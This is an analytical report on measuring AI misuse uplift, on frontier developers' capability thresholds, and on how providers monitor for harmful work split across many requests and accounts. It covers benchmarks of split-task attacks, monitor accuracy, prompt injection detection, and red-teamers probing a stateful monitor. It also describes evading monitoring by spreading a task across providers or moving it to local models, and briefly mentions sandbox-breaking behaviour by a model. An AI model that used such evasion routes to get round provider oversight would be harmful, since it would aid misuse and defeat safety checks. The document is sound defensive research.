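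The experts estimate each stage on the condition that the previous one succeeded, so dependence between stages is a smaller problem than in a simple product of averages. But Murray and colleagues don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, though a more profitable crime would presumably attract more criminals. They also expect to underestimate the total where rare events cause most of the damage, because their experts estimate averages and may not allow enough for extreme cases.

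The cyber calculations leave out defenders' use of AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Including it could change the result. In the ransomware table, the AI of October 2025 raises the success rate by a factor of about 1.7. If better defences reduced attackers' chances by a quarter at each of two stages, the overall rate would be multiplied by 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which would cancel the whole gain. The calculations also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system, so effective safeguards would lower the estimate further.

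The modellers accept most of these criticisms. They reply that anyone who decides whether to release a model already relies on assumptions about attackers, and that writing these down as numbers lets critics see which ones they dispute. Righetti has put his calculation online so that readers can enter their own values. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. If a calculation predicts that damage will increase tenfold and yearly losses don't change, someone has to review it, whereas a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

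This is a good argument for publishing the numbers, but it works best for large changes in common crimes. According to one survey that the cyber paper uses, the average cost of recovering from ransomware nearly halved between 2024 and 2025. Swings of that size could easily hide a real increase of 50% due to AI. Observation is almost no help for rare events. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15%, ten years would pass without one 98.5% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if the yearly chance were 1.0%, so a decade without an epidemic would hardly distinguish the two.

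### What to measure first

A sensitivity check changes one assumption at a time to see how much the estimate changes. In the published cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the overall uncertainty, so no single figure would resolve it. In other cases, one factor may contribute more than the rest.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a type of fraud costs $100 million a year without AI. The best guesses are that AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, their attempts by 1.2, their success rate by 1.5 and the damage per success by 1.1. The yearly loss becomes $297 million, so AI adds $197 million. The table shows how much the added loss changes when one factor moves across its plausible range and the others stay at their best guesses.

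| Factor | Best guess and range | Added loss at low end | Added loss at high end | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.0) | $98 million | $494 million | $396 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | $148 million | $271 million | $124 million |
| Success rate | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) | $138 million | $276 million | $139 million |
| Damage per success | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.2) | $170 million | $224 million | $54 million |

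The number of attackers and the success rate contribute equally to the best guess, since both rise by a factor of 1.5. But the factor for the number of attackers is much less certain, so a better study should measure it first. A rough study that narrowed its range to between 1.2 and 2.0 would reduce the spread by $238 million, while a perfect measurement of the success rate would reduce it by only $139 million. An uplift trial can measure the success rate but not the number of attackers, because the researchers recruit the participants themselves.

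## When is a small increase treated as too much?

Leading developers use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes this as an if-then principle. If a model can assist with dangerous biology, for example, then it must have stricter protections against misuse and theft. A developer could instead set a limit in dollars or deaths per year and hold back any model whose estimated harm exceeded it, but such a limit would be hard to apply when estimates for a single type of ransomware attack run from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

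A developer who uses a threshold accepts any increase that leaves the model below it. Whether a small increase counts as too much therefore depends on how the threshold is worded and on the evidence the developer uses to place the model above or below it.

### The wording of the thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for capabilities involving known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

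The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI says that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. The High definitions in the table come from the 2025 version, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The Critical entry follows OpenAI's later plain-language explanation. The Google DeepMind entries follow the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

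| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Harm | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No date given | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "significantly", "serious" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Creating and using a novel weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "functionally substitute" |
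| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Existing bottlenecks | Cyber operations on a larger scale | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not specified, since the model needs little guidance | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | "many", "well-protected" |
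| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | No date given | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | "severe" |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | No date given | Additional expected harm on a severe scale from high-impact attacks | "sufficient", "high impact" |

OpenAI's biology threshold has a pre-AI baseline, the tools of 2021, so it counts even help that older models already give.

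None of these definitions sets a minimum size for the increase. In the five-step plan, a model's help raised the chance of success from 3.1% to 5.0%. Under these definitions, one evaluator could call that significant because it is a 61% relative gain, and another could dismiss it because it is only 1.9 percentage points.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High cyber threshold as vague. It also points out that the threshold requires a model to automate parts of an attack, but a model could greatly help human attackers before it could automate anything.

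Most ordinary crime falls outside these thresholds. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other risks to its usage rules. The dating-app network that used Claude to send 2.36 million messages would therefore not have crossed any threshold in the table, no matter how many people it deceived.

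### Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. To reach CB-2, a model must go beyond significant help and let a team do without a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred in the world.

A model can add risk without removing that bottleneck. Suppose a team that already has the specialist has a 5% chance of success, and a model raises it to 7% by speeding up everyone else's work. The team is now 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the model hasn't replaced anyone, so this gain wouldn't count towards CB-2.

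Anthropic (2026) also revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published its assessment of Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier version, added in March 2025, covered models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would have been harder to clear under that wording, so a finding of "not crossed" is now less reassuring. The revision may still be sensible, since plenty of scientific software helps expert teams without making a new weapon much more likely.

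In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit a model's ability to replace a scarce expert.

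These decisions had less practical effect than they might seem to. A model that reaches CB-2 must have protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, and they must cover a wider range of uses. Anthropic had already given Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the generally available versions of its Mythos models.

More evidence is public for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes the system card, describes an exercise in which teams used the model on problems about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report in this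 or earlier exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The estimated labour saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, while the model's judgement was still poor. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2, which makes sense if the threshold concerns expert judgement. But an attacker who already has an expert might care more about the labour saved than about the model's judgement. The figures for time saved are guesses by participants and graders, not comparisons with people who worked without the model.

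*Fable and Mythos 5.2* supports the decision but recommends that Anthropic specify what result would have changed it. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to changing the decision or whether the standard has moved since the previous release.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each stage.

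This threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how much better people do with it, so testing for it requires no control group, and the result doesn't change if a competitor releases a similar model. But the threshold doesn't measure small uplift. A model just below it might make thousands of attackers slightly more successful and still be rated only High.

OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. Its framework requires safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a specialised model with the same rating. According to OpenAI, its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla considered highly severe, and with its help had developed working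 exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are concrete evidence of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, but they don't show how much guidance the researchers gave it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, says the company judges whether a model's combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

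### A threshold with a number

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research specifies the size of an increase, though it isn't about misuse. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* disputes the decision, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts recalculated the estimate 100 times, 32 results were 2 or higher. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all, because the policy also counts progress expected from future models.

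The disagreement continued, but the number gave critics something specific to check, which they don't have when a model's help is judged not "significant".

### Ten acceptable releases

Small increases can add up without crossing a threshold when developers compare each model only with the previous one. Suppose a developer approves any model that adds less than 10% to the expected harm from its predecessor. Ten releases in a row each add 5%, so all ten pass. Together they raise expected harm by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the developer had set a limit of 25% above the original level, the fifth release would have exceeded it, at 28%.

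Comparing a new model with a competitor's can hide even more of the increase. If two companies take turns making the ten releases, each can truthfully report that its model adds 5% to the risk from its rival's latest model. Someone who follows only one of the companies sees five such reports and calculates a total increase of 28%, though the actual increase is 63%.

A gain over the previous model is also harder to detect than the total gain over the original baseline. If people succeed at a task half of the time, the first 5% gain raises the rate to 52.5%, and a trial with 80% power would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it. The combined gain from ten releases would raise the rate to 81%, which would take only about 32 people per group to detect. A developer that tests every release against its predecessor could run ten large trials and find nothing significant, even though one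 modest trial against the original baseline would probably detect the increase. However, that trial needs people without access to AI, who are getting harder to recruit.

Anthropic compares models with one another when it assesses risk, though it doesn't use a simple 10% rule. It noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, which more capable models had set. It began its assessment of Claude Opus 5 by stating that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Its May report on Opus 4.8 also compared that model with a more capable one.

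If Anthropic has thoroughly assessed a stronger model, a weaker one is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the stronger one lacks. But the weaker model can still be more useful to criminals if it refuses less often, costs less or reaches more people. For example, in tests of agents without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

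Judging a new model by comparison with an earlier one is riskier when each model is slightly more capable than the last. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. It then cleared Opus 5.5, partly because it was similar to Mythos 5.1, and in November it cleared the somewhat stronger Mythos 5.2. Each decision may have been right, but if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the decision about Opus 5.5 could easily have repeated the error.

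The policy's reporting rules allow such a sequence. Between regular risk reports, Anthropic must analyse a newly released model if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. A system card counts as public analysis, so each release can raise the capability level against which the next model is compared. The regular reports partly correct for this because they appear every three to six months, cover every publicly deployed model and must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

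Whether an increase looks modest depends on how it is measured. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. Mythos 5.2 therefore found 10% more of the flaws and missed 44% fewer. An engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in scans of Firefox. A benchmark has little room to show such a difference when models already succeed on most of it.

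### Marginal risk or an overall limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues defend the use of marginal risk on practical grounds. Withholding a model prevents harm only if people who would misuse it lack an equally good substitute. An analysis that ignores substitutes can lead regulators to restrict a new model because of a danger that already existed, when better defences elsewhere would prevent more harm. Restricting open models also makes it harder for outside researchers to inspect and adapt them. Assessing marginal risk makes disagreements easier to locate, because analysts have to state what they assume about attackers and defences.

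Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It gave up that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models.

However, marginal risk can be zero for every developer even when the total risk is large. Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 10% with either of two equally capable models, neither of which has safeguards. If one developer withdraws its model, the attacker can use the other and still succeed 10% of the time. Both developers can truthfully report that their model adds no marginal risk, although together the models have made the attacker five times as likely to succeed. Every developer could use Anthropic's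 argument to justify continuing, and then nobody would reduce the total risk.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that neither developer would achieve anything by acting alone. That is a good reason for a developer not to withdraw its model alone, but also for a regulator to require safeguards on both models. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers.

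A fixed baseline keeps the total increase visible, but it has two problems. Blocking one new model would not return people to the tools of 2021, so comparing the model with those tools exaggerates what blocking it would achieve. And once every leading model has crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. The second problem matters less if crossing the threshold leads to safeguards rather than a ban, because all of those models may need safeguards.

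An overall limit on risk would also require someone to divide it among developers. In the example of ten releases, the fifth model took the total past the 25% limit, although it added the same percentage as each of the first four. Blocking only the fifth would reward whoever released models early. Requiring safeguards on all five would be fairer, but impossible to enforce for any that were open-weight.

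Anthropic's current policy combines the two approaches. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what benefits continuing would bring. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. These rules require Anthropic to document the total risk and make it harder to go ahead without scrutiny, but they don't limit how high that risk can be.

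### Combinations and small models

Capability thresholds usually apply to one developer's models. Anthropic's recommendations refer to individual users, small teams and well-resourced attackers, so they cover people who work together. They also cover harm through its products and through stolen models, which is broad enough to include help combined with other tools. But Anthropic's policy has no separate test for pairing Claude with another company's model. It compares the risks of competitors' models with Claude's and doesn't address what the models could do together. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold assumes the model has suitable tools and access.

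The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more explicit. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers to CBRN weapons or large cyberattacks, or significantly increases the damage that attackers can do. The sources of risk they must consider include access to tools, interactions with other AI models and the number of users. Considering these could bring small contributions into an assessment, though the code also leaves the meaning of "significantly" to judgement.

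The code also partly addresses the problem of ten releases. A developer can do less testing if a new model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A series of models that each improved by 5% wouldn't qualify.

However, the safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

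6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where tokens are words or parts of words. A model with seven billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly one-sixteenth of the EU's figure. Yet Mistral 7B, a model of about that size, doubled its success rate at writing deliberately flawed code when researchers paired it with a guarded model. Fraud and propaganda may need even less ability. A small model that writes passable messages can send millions of them, and anyone with a decent computer can run it without a provider watching.

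Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that compute is easy to calculate before a model is finished, and that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But the harm from a small model may depend on how many people use it and which stronger models they combine it with, and training compute measures neither.

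## Can a provider detect harm spread over many small requests?

Every request to a closed model passes through its provider, unlike requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer. The provider can therefore look for patterns across requests as well as for individual requests that are harmful in themselves.

A filter that reads only one request has too little information to recognise a pattern. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a criminal, and criminals send a certain request 1.5 times as often as honest users do. One such request raises the chance that its sender is a criminal from 0.01% to only 0.015%. If each request is independent evidence, ten from one account multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the chance to 0.6%. Twenty raise it to 25%. Weak evidence compounds as small gains in success do, but only if the provider considers the requests together.

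The pieces of evidence are rarely independent, though. A professional who tests networks for weaknesses also sends many requests of the kind criminals favour, so an honest tester's record can look more suspicious every week.

| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One request | Harm that is visible in the text | A purpose the text doesn't mention |
| One conversation | Steps that lead towards a harmful goal | Work that continues in another conversation |
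| One account | Related requests over weeks or months | Work under another name or with another provider |
| Several linked accounts | Similar or coordinated activity | Accounts with nothing visible in common, and other providers |

### A benchmark for split tasks

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for generating test questions about biology and cybersecurity. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier requests. The method is meant to measure how much a model with safeguards helps someone who splits up a harmful task, and how easily a provider could notice.

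Existing tests were unsuitable for this. Weak open-weight models could already answer many of the questions, which left little for a stronger model to add. Guarded models also rarely refused the questions, so users had no need to split them into smaller requests. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading test.

The new questions therefore had to be too hard for weak models, and guarded models had to refuse them. Capable models that didn't refuse also had to be able to answer them, since an impossible question would show no uplift. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidates by altering existing questions. Three capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and guarded models refused 1,227 of those. The researchers then removed every question that weak models answered correctly more than once in five tries. That left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates,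 along with some on cybersecurity. The steep drop at the last stage suggests that guarded models refuse many questions a weak model would answer correctly.

Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks T as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks completed correctly with the guarded model's help and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. This is absolute uplift with a weak model as the baseline, so it doesn't directly measure help to a person. The researchers regard the weak model as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a non-expert.

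Splitting tasks raised the success rate even against GPT-5, which answered almost none of the questions when asked directly.

The test has only 50 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak measure of practical ability, and three models can agree on a wrong answer. The gains were also smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

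### Judging a request or an account

To test detection, Brown and colleagues split up the refused questions, along with ordinary questions that guarded models answer on the same subjects. A detector had to classify each piece as coming from a refused question or an ordinary one.

They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. AUC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

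| Detector | Material judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | Single requests | 0.60 |
| Filter trained on examples of split tasks | Single requests | 0.76 |
| Same trained filter | An account's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Larger general model | Single requests | 0.71 |
| Same larger model | An account's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

The standard filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did little better than chance on pieces of split tasks. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, and training on examples raised that to 0.89. Jailbreaks are easier to detect because they usually still contain the harmful question.

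For the account-level test, the researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. Keeping only recent requests would lose older evidence, so they had the trained filter score every request and kept the 30 most suspicious. A language model then read those together and judged the user. The extra context helped the trained filter only a little but helped the larger model much more, probably because the larger model was better at working out what the separate requests had in common.

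The method's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) still fell sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. The method also treats each account as one person. People can open several accounts, though Brown and colleagues point out that this takes effort and may itself look unusual. When accounts are resold, a monitor may combine strangers' unrelated requests into a pattern that none of them intended.

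### Why most alerts are wrong

AUC doesn't depend on how common misuse is, but the share of alerts that are correct does. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million users, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about 0.9%, are correct.

That detector is much better than the one with an AUC of 0.86. If the scores of harmful and honest users followed bell curves of equal width, the weaker detector would catch only about 21% of harmful users at the same 1% false alarm rate, and about one in 470 of its alerts would be correct.

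A provider that suspended every flagged user in the first example would punish 111 honest people for each harmful one. It therefore needs people to review the alerts. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the flagged harmful users and 1% of the flagged honest ones, that would be 81 harmful users and about 100 honest ones. This is much more accurate, but more than half of the confirmed cases would still be mistakes. At ten minutes per alert, the review would take almost 1,700 hours.

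For this reason, it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A provider can begin by declining one sensitive request, asking about its purpose or requiring proof of identity, and suspend the account only when the evidence is strong. A mistaken suspension could hurt an honest user far more than an unnecessary question would. But when an agent is about to do serious damage, waiting for a reviewer may be worse than interrupting some honest work by mistake.

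### Following a conversation as it happens

A sequential monitor rechecks a conversation after each new message, so it can intervene before the work is finished. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested such monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. For split tasks, a monitor that read only the current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation so far reached 0.96. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless conversations, reading the whole conversation raised the share of harmful conversations caught from 78% to 96%.

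They also checked whether the first alert came at a useful time, between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor with the whole conversation gave a well-timed alert in only 17% of harmful cases, and the best monitor did so in about 50%. Most mistimed alerts came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early alert can still prevent harm, but it is based on less evidence and would interrupt more honest users.

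Many monitors also raised alarms when the agent had refused to do anything harmful. Most of the models tested flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, even when instructed to judge the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues count these alerts as errors because no harm was about to happen. But for a provider assessing an account, a refused request may be useful evidence of what the user wants.

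In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction comes from an outsider and the user is innocent. The monitor that judged the overall intent of the tasks detected these attacks only about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. An alert about an action is therefore a good reason to stop the agent, but not necessarily to suspend the user's account.

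All of these transcripts are synthetic. A false-alarm rate of 10% would also be far too high for a public service, because if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alert in a thousand would be correct. Results on other attacks can be much worse. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a sequential monitor caught 12% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 15% of harmless conversations.

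### Linking several accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to detect cyberattacks whose parts run under different accounts. The system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together. This happens rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

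| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts helped in both settings, but the share of attacks caught fell as the harmless traffic grew. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even in this test, refusing 1.5% of the 27,200 harmless conversations would mean about 400 wrongful refusals.

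Six people who fully understood how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses that the researchers used to improve it, but a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to detect, because attackers reused similar wording under different accounts. A provider that reads each conversation separately can't detect that repetition.

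### Monitoring in practice

Anthropic has described a working system of this kind, Clio, which summarises conversations, groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Staff can then look for patterns without reading millions of conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

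Clio found a network of accounts that were generating keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found coordinated accounts producing sexual role-play and others reselling access to Claude. These cases show that linking accounts can uncover abuse that a filter on single requests would miss, but nobody knows how much abuse there was in total, so we can't tell how much Clio missed.

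Clio works best when many conversations resemble one another. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it may miss harm spread over requests to different models. It is therefore better at finding a spam network than at finding one person planning an attack.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing filters, and found that they had wrongly flagged conversations about CVs, ordinary programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The company said it took no automatic action based only on Clio's groups.

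Clio's privacy protections depend on what Anthropic is using it for. For general research, Clio discards groups with too few users and removes descriptions that contain private information. Safety investigations skip both steps, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. They could hardly act against an abusive account without this access, but it reduces privacy for everyone under investigation, including people who turn out to be innocent. Even the protected summaries may expose private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract it.

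Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In a July update, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These totals show how much enforcement takes place, but they are poor evidence of harm prevented, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries and one person can lose many accounts.

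The rate of wrongful suspension is also unclear. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals for the second half of 2024. Successful appeals were about 4% of all appeals but only 0.14% of bans. Some honest users presumably never appealed, and some valid appeals may have been rejected. But many of the banned accounts may have been automated, with no honest owner to appeal.

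### Verified access

Providers can reduce mistakes by finding out who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find security flaws in some code, which could come from the code's maintainer or from an attacker. Proof of the user's identity and job might show which of them sent it, but more analysis of the request won't.

OpenAI began the scheme in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and describes a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them. Applicants must show government identification. A verified account would be especially valuable to criminals, who trade in stolen accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*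 reports that from September individual members also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the defensive level, and Anthropic and the US government jointly assess organisations for the most sensitive level. Members must normally let Anthropic store their data and have people review automated alerts, although some organisations are exempt from data storage. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. Verification therefore supplements monitoring, which is sensible because a verified employee can still misuse a model or lose control of an account.

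The published descriptions of these schemes don't report how much misuse they have prevented. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting approval within days of Anthropic's filters blocking his work. He doubts that the remaining ban on writing ransomware was a firm technical barrier. This is only one case, but it illustrates the trade-off. Looser filters help honest professionals but leave more to the provider's judgement about whom to trust. Strict checks can exclude capable people who work alone or can't easily document what they do.

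### Other providers and local models

When someone spreads a project over several providers, each has only part of the evidence. In the opening example, 20 weakly suspicious requests to one provider raised the chance that the user was a criminal to 25%. If the same user sent five requests to each of four providers, each provider would calculate a chance of less than 0.1%.

Companies could recover some of the lost evidence by sharing technical traces of attacks, details of payment methods that abusive accounts have used, or descriptions of new forms of misuse. Anthropic already publishes technical traces of some campaigns. None of the monitoring studies described here measured how much this sharing improves detection.

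Providers would learn more by exchanging whole conversations, but this would give several companies access to private material that a user had entrusted to one. It could also make mistakes worse, because if four providers all act on one company's false alarm, an honest user loses access to all four services at once. That danger would be smaller if providers shared only a narrow warning that each company had to check for itself.

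Providers cannot see work done on a local open-weight model, even if they share information with each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, for example, divided tasks between two models and gave the harmful part to such a model. Banned users can also switch to a local model, in which case they lose only the advantage that the hosted model had over the local one.

That advantage can be large even when the local model is just as capable. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of a person whose computer produces one token per second while a provider's hardware produces 100. A hosted service may also include useful tools or data. Losing the account would then slow the person down a great deal, but much less if they could rent similar hardware elsewhere.

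### Controls outside the model

Some controls work regardless of which model a person used. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If a plan depends on obtaining such DNA, this screening can block a step that advice from a chatbot can't complete.

In the earlier example of a plan with four easy steps and one hard one, a model's help with the easy steps raised the overall chance of success from 3.3% to 4.1%. Monitoring that removed all the model's help would bring that chance back to 3.3%. Screening that cut the chance of completing the hard step from 5% to 1% would lower the overall chance to 0.8%, even if the model kept helping with the easy steps.

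Monitoring would compare favourably with DNA screening if the model helped mainly with the hard step, or if the screening were easy to avoid. DNA screening protects only against plans that need made-to-order DNA, and only if the suppliers take part. Each supplier also has records of only its own orders, much as each AI provider has records of only its own users. But a DNA company has far fewer customers than a popular chatbot, and each customer must give a delivery address, so its staff can investigate a larger share of doubtful cases.

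Ordinary network defence has a similar advantage. Requiring a physical security key at login can make a stolen password useless. Dividing a company's network into separate parts can keep an intruder who has got into one computer from reaching others. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

However, each organisation has to adopt such defences itself, and many small businesses lack the staff or money to do it well. An AI provider can change one safeguard and affect millions of users the same day. The provider's monitoring is therefore most useful while its model offers something attackers can't easily get elsewhere, and outside controls matter more as substitutes improve.

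The best place for an outside control depends on the crime. If Anthropic had banned the studio that ran more than 20 dating apps with Claude, the studio could have moved its invented personas to an open-weight model. But it would still have needed app stores to distribute the apps and payment companies to collect the money.
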